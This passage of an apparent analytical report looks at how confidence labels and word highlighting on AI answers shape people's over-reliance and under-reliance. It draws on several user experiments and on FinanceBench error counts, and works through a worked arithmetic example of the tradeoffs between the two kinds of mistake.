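Some of the findings apply fairly directly. Users usually can't see how a program arrived at "high confidence", so they will probably read the words the same way whether they come from a model or a word count. The labels in the screenshot experiment were also unrelated to correctness, so they are a reasonable stand-in for a check that does no better than guessing, such as searching the whole filing for a number on FinanceBench.

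Estimating the harm from a partly informative check requires an analogy with the city-photo experiments. Suppose a product labelled each FinanceBench answer "low" if its figure was missing from the cited page and "high" otherwise. It would label 215 wrong answers "high" and 348 right answers "low". The experiments suggest that the misleading "high" labels would increase over-reliance and the misleading "low" labels would increase under-reliance. But the scores in those experiments were consistently too high or too low, whereas a number check goes wrong on particular kinds of answer. People who mostly ask for calculated figures would see far more misleading "low" labels than people who ask for figures printed in the filing.

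*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that people in traditional experiments accept or reject a single recommendation and often can't verify it. Chatbot users can rephrase the question, ask for an explanation or look the answer up. A "low" label could therefore be more useful in a product than in the income experiment, where people who distrusted the model could only fall back on a weaker guess. The medical experiment let people search, and accuracy still didn't improve, but its questions were deliberately hard for people without medical training.

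The share of wrong answers also affects which display looks best. Half of the model's answers in the medical experiment were wrong. If only 50 of 1,000 were wrong and people behaved the same way, those with no display would accept 26 wrong answers and reject 164 right ones. With word highlighting, they would accept 29 wrong answers and reject 108 right ones. Highlighting would reduce the total number of mistakes from 190 to 137 because it makes people agree more often with a model that is usually right. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, since accepting a wrong dose could injure someone, while rejecting a right answer may only mean a few more minutes of searching.
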